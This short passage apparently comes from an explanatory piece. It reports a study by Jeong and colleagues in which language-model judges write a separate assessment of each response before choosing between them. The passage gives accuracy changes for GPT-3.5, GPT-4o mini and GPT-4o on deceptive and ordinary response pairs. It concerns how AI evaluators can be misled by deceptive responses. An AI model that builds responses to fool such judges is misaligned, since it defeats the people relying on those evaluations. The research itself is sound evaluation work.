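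Jeong and colleagues therefore had judges write an assessment of each response alone, then read both assessments before choosing. This resembles Hsee and Zhang's advice for choosing speakers. On the deceptive pairs, the method raised GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. On ordinary responses, it made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67% to 64%.
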